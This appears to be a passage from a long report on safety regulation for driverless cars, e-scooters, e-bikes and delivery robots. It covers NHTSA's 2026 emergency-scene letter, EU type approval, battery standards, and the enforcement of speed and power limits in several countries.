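On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Mondaq (2026), which quotes the letter, describes cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Crash rates leave out these incidents unless the car hits something, so they would not include the death of a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a driverless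 car.

NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a weakness in the design, and rejected the claim that these were rare cases. The letter named no company and set no performance standard. NHTSA told developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and warned that it could use its enforcement powers.

So there was no common fix to test. Developers can let staff in an operations centre help a stuck car, but that may be too slow at a fire. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Stillman that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. These rules would help once a crew knows a car is in the way, but the car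 would still have to recognise a fire engine itself in the first minutes.

### Missing scenarios, wrong assumptions or accepted risks?

Developers probably did not forget these situations, since learner drivers study all three. They may well have missed variations, such as a school bus on the far side of a wide road or cones that a crew moved overnight. A scenario list can include "construction zone" and still omit the layout that the car can't handle.

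Wrong assumptions explain more of the failures. Level 4 design assumes that stopping safely is enough when the system cannot continue. That is usually true for the passenger, but the stopped car can block an ambulance behind it. Waymo's repair for construction zones failed within five months, which suggests that its engineers misjudged either the cause of the problem or how many situations it affected. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Waymo does not publish the documents it uses to decide on a release.

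Those documents would also show whether anyone had seen the risks and accepted them before release. It is easier to tell whether developers accepted risks once problems had appeared. From June, Waymo knew that its software could fail in construction zones, and by going back to the motorways it accepted whatever risk remained. The same applies to any developer that received NHTSA's letter and kept its cars running unchanged. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, and stopping the whole fleet would have put many passengers back into cars that crash more often. But keeping the cars off motorways until Waymo had shown that the repair worked would have put far fewer passengers back into those cars.

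These cars would have met a limit on crashes per mile throughout. They would have breached a standard based on how a good driver behaves, like the draft British principles, the first time one failed to stop for a school bus. NHTSA now plans a similar set of "behavioral competencies," with tests to measure them, which Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. Such tests would catch a car that never stops for school buses, but a few staged encounters would usually miss an occasional fault.

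## What must an e-scooter, e-bike or delivery robot prove before it is sold?

Most robotaxi regulators want to see evidence before a vehicle enters service. The maker of an e-scooter or e-bike can usually sign its own declaration of safety, keep the supporting papers on file and start selling. Some countries also require a check before anyone may ride the device on a public road, so shops can legally sell devices that are not allowed on those roads.

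### Two e-scooters and a saddle

In the EU, an e-scooter with a top speed of 25 km/h and a saddle 60 cm above the ground needs type approval, as a moped does, but it would not need approval without the saddle, even with the same frame, motor, battery, brakes and top speed.

This follows from Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013). Besides the exclusions mentioned in the first chapter, the article excludes vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h and two-wheelers whose seating point is no higher than 54 cm. If the manufacturer lowers the saddle to 50 cm, the vehicle again needs no type approval. The Benelux Union (2026), which represents Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, uses the saddle as an example of similar vehicles falling under different rules.

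If anything, the saddle makes the scooter safer, because a seated rider can brake harder without pitching over the front wheel. A rider who holds their body stiff pitches over when braking exceeds *g* × *d* ÷ *h*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, *d* is the distance from the front axle back to the rider's centre of mass, and *h* is the height of that centre. If *d* is 0.6 metres, the limit is about 5.3 metres per second squared for a standing rider with a centre of mass at 1.1 metres, and about 7.4 for a seated rider with a centre of mass at 0.8 metres.

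### What the manufacturer declares

*Analysis of Regulation and Legislation Concerning Escooters Throughout the European Union* (Cvahte Ojsteršek, Topolšek and colleagues, 2026) lists EU acts that apply to devices outside the regulation. These acts cover product safety, market surveillance, batteries, electromagnetic interference, hazardous substances and waste, and they treat the e-scooter as a product rather than a means of transport.

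The main engineering duty comes from EU machinery law, which requires the manufacturer to identify the risks, design against them, collect the evidence in a technical file, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. The file is a little like a safety case, but for most machines no outside body has to see it before sale, and it may never be read.

The European standard EN 15194 describes how to test pedal-assist e-bikes, and EN 17128 covers e-scooters and self-balancing vehicles. Both are voluntary, but EN 15194 is a harmonised standard, so authorities must presume that an e-bike built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Benelux Union notes that e-scooters have no harmonised technical requirements. An inspector who doubts an e-bike's brakes can therefore compare them with an agreed test, but has to argue from general duties when the brakes are on a scooter.

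According to ETSC's *European Commission study sets out regulatory options for 'personal mobility devices'* (2024), many member states have no legally enforced technical standards for the road safety of personal mobility devices, and some products reach the market with weak frames or ineffective brakes. National parliaments can fill this gap. Cyprus, for example, now requires scooters to comply with European safety standards and carry the certification marks, according to Cyprus Mail's *E-scooter age limit rise to 17 goes into force* (2026).

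### A common European approval

In 2024 the European Commission published a study by TRL, a British transport research company, and the German engineering firm fka. The study considered four options:

1. do nothing;
2. bring the devices under Regulation 168/2013;
3. write separate approval schemes for particular groups of device;
4. create one approval scheme for all of them.

Guy, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *EC Study on the need for harmonised rules to support micro mobility*, prefer the single scheme because it would cause the least disruption and could accommodate devices not yet invented. It would cover any device with a top speed of at most 25 km/h, a laden mass of at most 250 kg and acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, a device takes about 3.5 seconds to reach 25 km/h. They also propose technical requirements for 13 other characteristics. They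 would keep the current rules for pedal-assist e-bikes for now, since these work reasonably well.

*Study on the need for harmonised rules* (Marotta, 2025), presented for the Commission, covered 433 devices in its market survey. The median top speed of a standing e-scooter was 25 km/h, but the fastest could reach 170 km/h. Half of the electric unicycles could reach 60 km/h or more. Under the proposal, faster devices would fall under the existing type-approval rules, but those rules exclude self-balancing and seatless vehicles. Unless lawmakers also removed these exclusions, neither set of rules would cover a 60 km/h unicycle.

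Marotta compared four national limits for e-scooters:

| Country | Maximum mass | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 25 kg | 20 km/h |
| Spain | 50 kg | 25 km/h |
| Germany | 55 kg | 20 km/h |
| Netherlands | 55 kg | 25 km/h |

Segway Ninebot sells the same scooter in a 20 km/h version in Germany and a 25 km/h version in Spain. In May 2025 it was also on sale in Ireland and the Netherlands, where the company's website said riding it was illegal. The survey found 39 e-scooters that were legal in the other three countries but not in Ireland.

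The European Commission has moved slowly since the study. In December 2025 the Netherlands and 15 other member states asked for an EU system resembling type approval (Council of the EU, *European Policy for Personal Mobility Devices*, 2025). France, Italy and Spain were not among them. In February 2026 the Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) cited the study and said the Commission was considering how to respond. In June, replying to a parliamentary question from Ní Mhurchú, *Proposal for a mandatory e-permit for e-scooter and e-bike users* (2026), the Commission promised only to draw conclusions on the benefits of common technical specifications and to prepare guidance. The same month, the Benelux Union called for a legislative proposal "without delay".

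### Germany, and the Netherlands after Oss

Germany has required national approval for e-scooter models since it legalised e-scooters in 2019. The process resembles type approval for cars on a smaller scale. The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks a model's brakes, lights and handling before granting a permit, and each scooter then needs an insurance plate before anyone rides it on the road.

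The Netherlands moved to full type approval after a train hit a Stint at a level crossing in Oss on 20 September 2018, killing four children. The Stint was an electric cart that childcare staff drove standing up, with room for about ten children. It fell outside EU type approval, so the minister had admitted it to the roads in 2011 as a "special moped", a national category with much lighter requirements. The minister based that decision on a limited technical inspection and the ministry's own judgment, without continuing checks on production.

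After the accident, the minister took the Stint off the road, and the ministry reported that carts in use differed from the version it had approved. An inspection in 2011 could not have shown how carts would be built in 2017. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the ministry had given more weight to innovation than to safety.

The Dutch government then wrote a new framework for light electric vehicles, a group that includes some cargo bikes. Its *Reflections of the Netherlands upon European policy for Personal Mobility Devices* explains that it chose to require full type approval to check the vehicle and guarantee production quality. This requirement delayed legal sales. According to the Benelux Union, the first type-approved e-scooter went on sale in the Netherlands only on 1 July 2025, and illegal models were still on Dutch roads a year later.

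The Dutch government now considers full type approval too burdensome for some manufacturers and wants the EU to adopt a lighter version. The lighter version seems reasonable for a scooter carrying one adult. It would be a poor choice for a cart full of children, who cannot judge whether the vehicle is safe or refuse the ride, so a single European scheme should keep the stricter check for vehicles like the Stint.

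### Great Britain

British law combines the two approaches awkwardly. A seatless e-scooter does not need approval as a moped, but traffic law still treats it as a motor vehicle, which needs registration, insurance and a licensed driver. Private owners have no practical way to meet these conditions, so they may ride only on private land with the landowner's permission.

Rental scooters in the official trials get around this through special rules. The transport department approves the models, and operators must insure them and limit their speed to 15.5 mph. Shops can sell faster scooters to anyone without that approval. Global Highways' *UK eyes e-scooter design regulations* reports that the department would need new powers from Parliament to regulate a category of light zero-emission vehicles. The department has already paid for some of the research. The Institute of Acoustics' *Report considers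 noise alerts if e-scooters are to be legal* (2025) describes a study of artificial warning sounds that would let pedestrians hear a scooter coming.

Pedal-assist e-bikes within the regulation's limits of 250 watts and 25 km/h have an easier position, because traffic law treats them as bicycles.

### The United States

Two federal agencies regulate these vehicles. NHTSA covers motor vehicles, which the law defines as vehicles made primarily for public streets. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most other powered vehicles that consumers use, including rental e-scooters. This boundary is strange because rental scooters spend nearly all their time on streets and pavements. Road vehicles generally have an identification number and may have lights and mirrors. Staff at the two agencies consult each other about products that are hard to classify.

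Consumer law reverses the burden of proof used in type approval. The CPSC must show that a product is dangerous before it can impose a standard. It must also find that the voluntary standard is inadequate or that too few products comply with it, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would be enough.

The evidence on battery safety has come from fires. Hoverboards reached the mass market in 2015 without a standard for their batteries, and some caught fire. In 2016 UL, the American standards organisation behind UL 4600, published UL 2272 for the electrical systems of hoverboards and similar devices. UL 2849 now covers e-bike systems, and UL 2271 covers battery packs.

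In June 2026, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026) proposed making the three standards mandatory, with additions. The agency knew of 227 incidents between 2019 and 2023 that the rule might have prevented, in which 39 people died. The agency also found that the standards did not cover every hazard and that the market as a whole did not substantially comply with them.

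The proposal would require tamper-resistant battery cases for all the products. Electronics would have to prevent charging while the cells are still too hot from riding, and batteries would have to withstand a charger with reversed polarity. *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns that even products with current UL certificates would probably need design changes, new tests or new labels. The rule would apply 180 days after the agency publishes a final version (Hawkins, 2026, *Why Is the US Regulating E-Bike and Scooter Batteries?*). Until then, buyers depend on voluntary standards, retailers' conditions and city and state rules.

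Even a good test can miss a rare manufacturing defect. The electronics that protect a battery can disconnect it when it overheats, but the CPSC notes that they cannot stop a fire caused by a manufacturing defect inside a cell. If one battery in 100,000 has such a defect, a laboratory that tests 20 batteries has about a one in 5,000 chance of including a defective one. If the model sells 200,000, about two defective batteries would end up in people's homes. Preventing those fires depends on quality control in the factory, which the Dutch added after the Stint.

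The proposal covers only electrical hazards, so it would not make a scooter's maker prove that its brakes work.

California acted first on e-bikes with SB 1271, which requires sellers to have certification to UL 2849 for the electrical system and UL 2271 for the battery, and to produce test reports on request. The National Law Review's *California's Recent E-Bike Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the law covers new bikes but not used ones, and rentals only from 2028. The law also limits an e-bike's motor to 750 watts of *continuous* power. That limit does not by itself restrict short peaks, although the article describes it as closing a loophole for bikes that briefly surge. A federal rule could also displace some state battery requirements.

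### Delivery robots

In the United States, states decide which delivery robots may use the pavement, mostly by limiting their weight and speed. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017, for robots of up to 50 pounds travelling at up to 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of up to 550 pounds, excluding cargo, at up to 12 mph on pavements and 25 mph on roads. States also commonly require brakes, a marker that identifies the owner, and liability insurance.

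These requirements cover the machine and its owner, but they generally do not include a test of whether the robot detects a toddler, a white cane or a wheelchair, the ability that matters most on a pavement. The company that operates the robot decides whether it detects them well enough, much as an American carmaker does with an ADS.

The UN rules do not fill this gap. GlobalAutoRegs lists Regulation 185 as covering categories M1 to M3, N1 to N3, L6 and L7, which are cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers for the road. A pavement robot drives itself but is in none of these categories, so no authority will ask for its safety case under that regulation. In the EU, a robot that cannot exceed 6 km/h also falls outside Regulation 168/2013, so its manufacturer mainly has to follow machinery law.

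A small difference in design can therefore determine whether a company needs a federal exemption. Nuro needed one, with reporting conditions, for a driverless delivery vehicle that used the road, but a company with a smaller robot on the pavement would not, even though its robot travels among pedestrians.

### Is lighter proof justified?

The usual defence of these lighter rules is that small, slow vehicles do less damage. A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. EIT Urban Mobility's *Urban Mobility Next #4* notes that the International Transport Forum classifies light vehicles by mass and maximum speed for this reason.

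| Vehicle | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot at Virginia's 2017 limits | 23 kg | 16 km/h | 0.2 kJ |
| E-scooter with rider | 100 kg | 25 km/h | 2.4 kJ |
| Delivery robot at Pennsylvania's pavement limits | 250 kg | 19 km/h | 3.6 kJ |
| Heaviest device under the TRL and fka proposal | 250 kg | 25 km/h | 6.0 kJ |
| Fastest e-scooter in the EU survey, with rider | 100 kg | 170 km/h | 111 kJ |
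| Car | 2,000 kg | 50 km/h | 193 kJ |

The car has 80 times the energy of the ordinary scooter and its rider. This is a good reason to ask less of the scooter's maker, but it exaggerates the difference for a pedestrian. A person is too light to stop a car, so the car keeps most of its energy after the collision. If the vehicle and the pedestrian move on together, the energy that goes into damage is

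½ × (*m*₁ × *m*₂) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *v*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *v* is the vehicle's speed. For a pedestrian of 75 kg, that is about 1 kJ with the scooter and 7 kJ with the car. The car is still far more dangerous, but by this measure the ratio is seven, not 80. The calculation is crude, because it ignores which part of the body takes the blow and how the person falls.

The argument also depends on the speed limit. Riding at 50 km/h instead of 25 quadruples the scooter's kinetic energy, and the fastest scooter in the survey has more than half the energy of the car. A manufacturer that seeks lighter treatment on the grounds of low speed should at least have to prove how fast its product can go.

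Most of the risk from an e-scooter falls on its rider, who chose to take it. The Straits Times' *Paris orders e-scooter users to wear helmets, reflective gear* reports that 79 people were killed on motorised mobility devices in France in 2025, up from 45 the year before. In The Brussels Times' *Mobility Minister calls for stricter rules for e-scooters* (2026), Brussels' mobility minister put the risk of a serious accident at ten times that of a bicycle and blamed a "catapult effect". Adults may accept risks like this, as they do with motorcycles, but only if they know about them, and a buyer can't tell from a web page whether a frame will crack.

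Rider consent is a much weaker justification for battery risks, because a scooter that catches fire in a hallway can kill neighbours who have never ridden one. Of the CPSC's 227 incidents, 39 involved multiple deaths and injuries. Consent cannot justify the risks of delivery robots, because they have no rider and all the physical risk falls on other people.

A small risk per device adds up when many devices are sold. The CPSC counted 81 firms supplying 704 e-scooter models to the American market. If full approval cost $50,000 per model, it would add $2.50 to the price of each scooter for a model that sells 20,000 units and $100 for one that sells 500. The added cost could drive low-selling models off the market. Letting models with the same frame, brakes and battery share one approval would reduce that problem.

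Thousands of riders should also produce injury data much faster than a test fleet of robotaxis, but so far the data are poor. The EU's crash database began recording these devices as a separate category only in 2023, and the Benelux Union said in 2026 that the Netherlands had no reliable figures. Dirk Lauwers, a mobility expert who wants Brussels to ban private scooters, cites Antwerp police figures of five accidents with private scooters for every one with a rental. That ratio doesn't show which is more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how far each group rode.

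### Scaling the evidence to the risk

European drone rules offer a more systematic way to decide how much proof to ask for. A company that wants to fly in a way the basic rules do not allow can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. In version 2.0, the assessment works like this:

1. The operator describes the flight and rates the risk to people on the ground from 1 upwards. The rating depends on the drone's size and energy, whether the pilot can see it, and how many people are below.
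2. The operator may lower the rating with safeguards, such as a parachute.
3. The operator rates the risk of hitting another aircraft.
4. The two ratings together give a level from I to VI.
5. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 24 safety objectives, and how much proof the authority wants.

There are three grades of proof. The lowest requires the operator to declare that it meets the objective. The middle grade requires evidence, such as test results, and the highest requires an independent body to check that evidence.

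A drone less than a metre across, with less than 700 joules of energy, rates 2 if the pilot keeps it in sight over a sparsely populated area. The same drone rates 5 if it flies out of sight over a town. With the lowest air risk, the first flight is at level I and the second at level IV, so the operator has to prove more for the second. Version 2.5, from 2024, uses speed instead of energy bands and classifies the ground below by population density, but the principle is the same.

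A similar scale for light vehicles would vary the evidence required more than the present rules do. A manufacturer's declaration could be enough for the bell and mudguards of a 25 km/h scooter. Brakes and frames would need test results on file. Batteries would need checks by an independent laboratory and factory inspections, because a battery failure can also endanger neighbours. A 250 kg robot on a crowded pavement would need an independent test of how well it detects people and stops for them. The same robot could need much less evidence for use on an enclosed industrial site.

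The drone method assesses a particular operation by a known company, so it suits delivery robots and rental fleets. It does not suit privately owned scooters, because their owners can ride anywhere and no authority could assess every trip. For small drones, the EU instead uses class marks on the product, which determine how close to people the pilot may fly. Scooters could carry marks that determine whether riders may use cycle lanes or only roads. This would work only while each scooter kept the speed and power it had when the manufacturer tested it.

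## Why are the rules for e-scooters and e-bikes so often broken?

Many e-scooters and e-bikes on public roads are faster or more powerful than the law allows. Nobody knows what share, because inspectors and police mostly check where they expect to find violations. Their results still show where the rules fail, and much of that failure happens before police stop a rider.

### Shops in Britain and New York

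In January 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had checked 47 e-scooter retailers in 2024–25 and recorded 42 problems. It had recorded 41 problems at 58 retailers in 2023–24 and 79 at 93 in 2022–23 (Parallel Parliament, *Electric Bicycles and Electric Scooters*, 2026). The agency was counting retailers that sold e-scooters illegally or without proper guidance on the legal restrictions, although *DVSA uncovers widespread illegal e-scooter operations putting Britons at risk* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that the devices had mostly failed UK standards. Shops may sell private e-scooters for use on private land, so a shop could fail the check with well-made scooters or pass it with dangerous ones by displaying the right notice.

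The DVSA did not choose the retailers at random. The minister blamed the high failure rate in 2024–25 on online sellers, which made up a larger share of the agency's checks that year. The rise in the failure rate from 71% to 89% may therefore be due only to the change in which sellers the agency checked.

The agency's own report, DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* (2025), covers the calendar year 2024, so its numbers differ from the minister's. Staff found 46 e-scooter suppliers through online research and trade events. Twelve advertised correctly, and ten advertised scooters for roads and pavements with no warning. Another 14 included a disclaimer about private land but showed pictures of people riding in the street. The report gives no result for the remaining ten. DVSA staff also posed as customers in 21 shops, and 18 of the shops gave them all the correct legal information.

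Streetsblog NYC's *The Dark Web* reports that New York's police and transport department identified 74 shops selling illegal electric two-wheelers in early 2026 and visited or contacted them. By April they had issued only six criminal summonses. The police called this a high level of compliance, which fits what the reporter saw in two scooter businesses. But nobody at city level was watching online sales, so the six summonses are weak evidence of how many illegal machines New Yorkers were buying.

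### Delivery bikes in Melbourne

Monash University researchers observed more than 27,000 two-wheelers at eight busy sites in inner Melbourne in May 2025. VACC's *Delivery e-bike safety concerns revealed in landmark Melbourne study* reports that delivery e-bikes made up 47% of the total, only 4% of their riders were pedalling, and almost one in five exceeded 25 km/h, the speed at which a legal motor must stop helping. The fastest reached 54 km/h.

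Any rider may stop pedalling for a moment, so the 4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Speed and pedalling together are more informative. According to SBS's *E-mobility rules toughen — but young Australians remain vulnerable. Here's why*, only 3% of delivery riders were pedalling while travelling above 25 km/h. Even if that means 3% of all delivery riders and not just of the fast ones, more than four in five of the fast ones were not pedalling. Unless they were rolling downhill, their bikes were illegal, which means at least one delivery bike in six was illegal. The true share is probably much higher, because an illegal bike looks legal when it is ridden slowly.

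The result applies to delivery riders in the city centre, not to commuters or teenagers in the suburbs. VACC, the motor-trade body that commissioned the study, campaigns for e-bike registration, which is a reason to read its press release carefully, though the campaign does not change what the observers counted.

### Seizures in Europe

European Cycling Industries' *Safeguarding the European E-Bike Market* (2026) collects figures from customs, police and trade bodies. The breaches are of very different kinds.

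| Country | Finding | Type of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Over 16,500 vehicles seized at Rotterdam, July to September 2024 | Motor vehicles imported as e-bikes |
| Ireland | Over 4,000 e-bikes seized in May 2025 | About €2.3 million in unpaid import duties |
| Greece | About 360 containers held at Piraeus in June 2025 | Undeclared e-bikes |
| France | 8% of vehicles sold as e-bikes | Legally two-wheeled motor vehicles |
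| Italy | 20,000 to 25,000 sold a year, by a trade body's estimate | Failure to meet technical rules |
| Germany | An estimated 725,000 tuning kits sold, 2018 to 2022 | Parts that can make a legal bike illegal |

Adding these numbers together would exaggerate the danger, because an e-bike on which the importer paid too little duty may be safe. Seizures also rise when customs officers inspect more. Only the French figure is a share of sales, and it leaves out bikes that owners modify later. European Cycling Industries, which represents manufacturers who compete with cheap imports, wants stricter border checks, but it also says the data are patchy and hard to compare between countries.

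### From the factory to the street

A factory outside the EU might build an e-bike with a 750-watt motor, three times the European limit for a bicycle, and a throttle that works without pedalling. The factory breaks no law if its own country allows such a machine.

Enforcement first fails at import. The importer can declare an e-bike as an ordinary bicycle, ship it in pieces as spare parts, or post it straight to the buyer as a low-value gift. Customs officers can't tell from the box or the papers how powerful the motor is. Missing papers are easier to spot, though a forged certificate might get a product through. According to a government *Product Safety Report*, Britain rejected and destroyed one imported scooter because there was no evidence that anyone had assessed it or its battery against the safety standards.

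Australia's federal government relaxed its import rules in 2021. Alexa Delbosc of Monash University told SBS that companies could then declare vehicles to be for private roads and sell them for public use, or modify a compliant bike after it cleared the border so that it no longer complied. E-bike imports grew from 9,000 in 2017 to 200,000 in 2022, an increase Delbosc attributes only partly to the rule change. The government brought back a stricter standard in late 2025, but thousands of overpowered machines were already in the country (University of Queensland, 2026).

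Illegal e-bikes are also sold through online marketplaces. EU law requires someone based in the EU to be responsible for an e-bike's compliance, but many e-bikes sold directly to consumers have no such person. Streetsblog found that Amazon would not deliver the 3,000-watt version of one machine to New York City but did offer the 1,000-watt and 1,500-watt versions there, although the city's limit is 750 watts. Amazon can evidently block sales by place and power, but it set the threshold too high. It removed listings for illegal e-bikes in California in May, a month after the state's attorney general warned retailers. In Britain, the DVSA had more than 300 listings taken off Amazon and 132 off eBay in 2024.

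An e-bike or scooter can be legal when sold and become illegal if its owner removes the speed limit. The seller calls the machine an e-bike and may set its software to stop helping at 25 km/h. One New York shop distributes a scooter brand whose fastest models reach 68 mph. It uses a speed-limiting wire to hold the scooters it sells in the city to 15 mph, and it warns customers not to tamper with the wire. In KFF Health News' *Kids and Teens Go Full Throttle for E-Bikes as Federal Oversight Stalls*, a Colorado school official said that children learn from YouTube how to disable the limiter. Britain's transport department said in May 2025 that it had no plans to assess a ban on devices that remove the limit (Parallel Parliament's *Electric Scooters* (2025)).

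Buyers sometimes ride a device without knowing that it is illegal. Victoria's transport department accepted that one rider "apparently did not know" his e-bike was non-compliant, according to Insurance Business' *E-bike registration off the table as Victoria defers change*. The rules on where to ride are confusing too. A submission to the Queensland Parliament cites a survey of 461 e-scooter riders in which about two thirds could say correctly where they were allowed to ride, but 64% had felt confused when deciding where to ride.

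The consequences can be severe for other people. On 28 May 2026 a scooter with a top speed of 53 mph hit the cyclist Dmytro Stechenko head-on on the Queensboro Bridge bike path in New York, killing him and the scooter's rider. In New South Wales an overpowered e-bike counts as an uninsured motor vehicle, so an injured pedestrian may be able to claim only from the rider, as Mondaq's *New E-Bike Laws In NSW* explains.

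### What a police officer can check

A roadside stop is the last chance to detect an illegal device, but officers cannot reliably identify one by its appearance. Many fat-tyred bikes comply fully despite their bad reputation in several countries, while an ordinary-looking bike may have a modified motor. The law limits a motor's continuous power, which an officer cannot see. Delbosc says that calling in electricians to test every suspect bike would severely strain police resources.

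Speed is easier to measure, and it reveals something about power. For an upright rider on a flat road, with a combined weight of 100 kg, air and rolling resistance absorb roughly:

- 175 watts at 25 km/h
- 400 watts at 35 km/h
- 800 watts at 45 km/h

A legal motor gives no assistance above 25 km/h, and an ordinary cyclist can sustain perhaps 100 to 200 watts. So a rider who holds 35 km/h on the flat without great effort is almost certainly on an illegal machine, and a speed gun is enough to show it. But an officer can't tell from a speed of 20 km/h whether a machine is legal.

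For those cases police can put the bike on a portable dynamometer, a set of rollers that measures how fast the motor turns the wheel without help from the rider. Nottinghamshire police began using one in January 2026, and forces in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany have similar equipment. But the rollers measure only the mode the bike is in at that moment, so a bike passes if its owner has installed software that switches it back to legal settings. European Cycling Industries concludes that police cannot effectively enforce the limits on the road and that customs must stop more machines at the border. Border checks would help with illegal imports but would not stop owners from fitting tuning kits to legal bikes.

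### Electric motorcycles in the e-bike statistics

E-scooters and e-bikes are also mislabelled in injury records. *Safety of Micromobility* (Cherry, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed American rules and data, searched ten years of Tennessee crash reports for e-bike and e-scooter cases, and linked crash records to hospital records in a separate case study. Device definitions differed between databases, police often recorded e-scooter riders as pedestrians, and hospital records did not reliably show what the patient had been riding. Many of the injuries came from falls or hitting objects, with no car involved, and such cases are easy to miss in police data, which mostly cover collisions with motor vehicles.

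American states usually sort e-bikes into three classes, with motors of up to 750 watts and top assisted speeds of 20 or 28 mph. Some bikes switch between classes at the press of a button. Electric motorcycles sold as e-bikes fit none of the classes, and the trade association PeopleForBikes says they fall into a regulatory gap between the two federal agencies that might act against them. Hospitals may well record injuries from these motorcycles as e-bike injuries.

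In a hypothetical city, riders of 10,000 legal e-bikes suffer 20 serious injuries a year, and riders of 1,000 electric motorcycles suffer 30. If the hospital records them all as e-bikes, the rate appears to be 4.5 injuries per 1,000 machines, when the true rates are two for e-bikes and 30 for electric motorcycles. If the number of electric motorcycles then doubles, the city will report a 60% rise in e-bike injuries, although legal e-bikes are as safe as before.

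The city might respond by requiring a licence for every e-bike. If that halved legal riding, it would prevent about ten injuries and stop 5,000 people from riding. Taking half the electric motorcycles off the road would prevent 15 injuries and affect 500 people. In January 2026, New Jersey passed a law similar to the first policy, requiring a licence and registration for most legal e-bikes.

The University of Queensland (2025) published an article arguing that battery fires and lethal crashes are "overwhelmingly due to non-compliant e-bikes". This is plausible because those machines are much faster, but the same gap in the data weakens the claim, since Australia has no national record of e-scooter and e-bike deaths that would confirm the proportion. The 14 deaths in 2025 cited by Queensland's police minister involved all "e-mobility devices", legal or not (Queensland Government, 2025).

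### Queensland and New South Wales

Queensland police began a campaign against illegal riding in November 2025. By late January they had issued 2,794 fines and seized 142 non-compliant devices, according to the Queensland Government (2026). Although some officials presented the campaign as a crackdown on overpowered machines, about 2,100 of the fines, or three quarters, were for riding without a helmet, which an officer can see from across the road. Another 80 were for speeding.

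Since 1 July 2026, police in Queensland have been able to seize and destroy illegal devices. From the end of February 2027, every e-bike in public use must also carry a label showing that it meets the European standard EN 15194, and e-scooters must not be able to exceed 25 km/h under motor power. The Queensland Government expects the label to help police identify legal bikes. The label moves the technical check from the roadside to the laboratory, which is sensible, but it cannot show whether the owner later modified the motor. Fines start at A$500 for fake labels and A$600 for riding a non-compliant e-bike. An assurance scheme will help owners of some bikes that were already legal meet the requirement.

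New South Wales was slower with sellers. NSW Fair Trading's *Statement of Regulatory Intent* (2025) postponed compulsory testing and certification of e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries to 1 February 2026, to give businesses time to obtain test reports. The safety standards had applied since February 2025, but the regulator promised to inspect and advise for that year without penalising anyone, though it could still act if there was a significant risk of harm. A shop could therefore break the new standards for 12 months with little risk of a penalty, and batteries sold in that time are still in people's homes.

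Riders got less time, as police gained the power to seize and destroy non-compliant machines on 21 August 2026 and, with transport officers, took 36 e-bikes on Sydney's Northern Beaches on 11 September. Cohen (2026) reports in *Crushing end for confiscated e-bikes* that a wrecking yard was due to crush 23 of them on 1 October, while appeals held up the other 13. One of the e-bikes, which police took from a 14-year-old boy, could exceed 90 km/h. By the calculation above, that takes nearly 6 kilowatts, more than 20 times the 250-watt limit that the state will impose in 2029.

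Neither the rider nor the rider's immediate family can appeal. An owner outside the family can appeal, but has to show that the illegal use happened without their knowledge and consent. Parents who bought the bike in good faith from a dishonest shop therefore have no way to get it back.

The state opposition called the crushing a photo opportunity, and it has a point. Around 600,000 households in New South Wales own an e-bike. If only one in 20 of them had an illegal one, police would need 16 years to seize them all at one such operation a week. Crushing can still deter riders if they hear about it and believe it could happen to them, and the minister clearly intended the publicity. One batch of 23 bikes is far too little evidence to judge whether crushing deters riders.

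### The case against a crackdown

Delivery riders who are paid per delivery have a strong reason to go faster. A 3 km trip takes about seven minutes at 25 km/h and five at 35 km/h, so the higher speed saves about 40 minutes over 20 trips. The app company and the customer also benefit, but the rider pays the fine and loses the bike. Delivery riders are also the easiest people to stop because they are on the street all day. Police in Melbourne focused on them in a June 2026 operation that had produced 174 fines for non-compliant e-bikes by 24 June (Victoria Police's *Police conduct major e-bike crackdown* (2026)).

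This is a good argument for pursuing sellers and delivery companies too, but a weaker one for leaving riders alone, because pedestrians bear some of the risk. In the Monash study, up to a third of delivery riders used the footpath and 15% rode the wrong way.

The environmental objection is that harsh enforcement frightens people away from a cheap, low-carbon way to travel. The University of Queensland article that blames illegal machines for most deaths also argues that legal e-bikes could greatly reduce car use. European Cycling Industries warns the industry's campaigners not to give the impression that all e-bikes are dangerous, and fears that too much pressure could make the illegal ones more attractive. Seizing a 90 km/h machine does little harm to the climate if its owner buys a legal e-bike instead, but more if a delivery rider switches to a petrol moped. The objection is strongest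 against rules like New Jersey's, which burden people who already comply.

VACC and the New South Wales opposition want registration so that police can identify riders, and Victoria has put it off. A plate would help police trace someone who hits a pedestrian and rides away, but they would still have to find out how powerful the motor was.

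## Why are driverless vehicles hard to hold to the rules?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found nobody in the driver's seat. They knew whose car it was, which police often do not know with an illegal e-scooter. But according to Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, the department said it could not issue a ticket without a human driver, so it reported the fault to Waymo.

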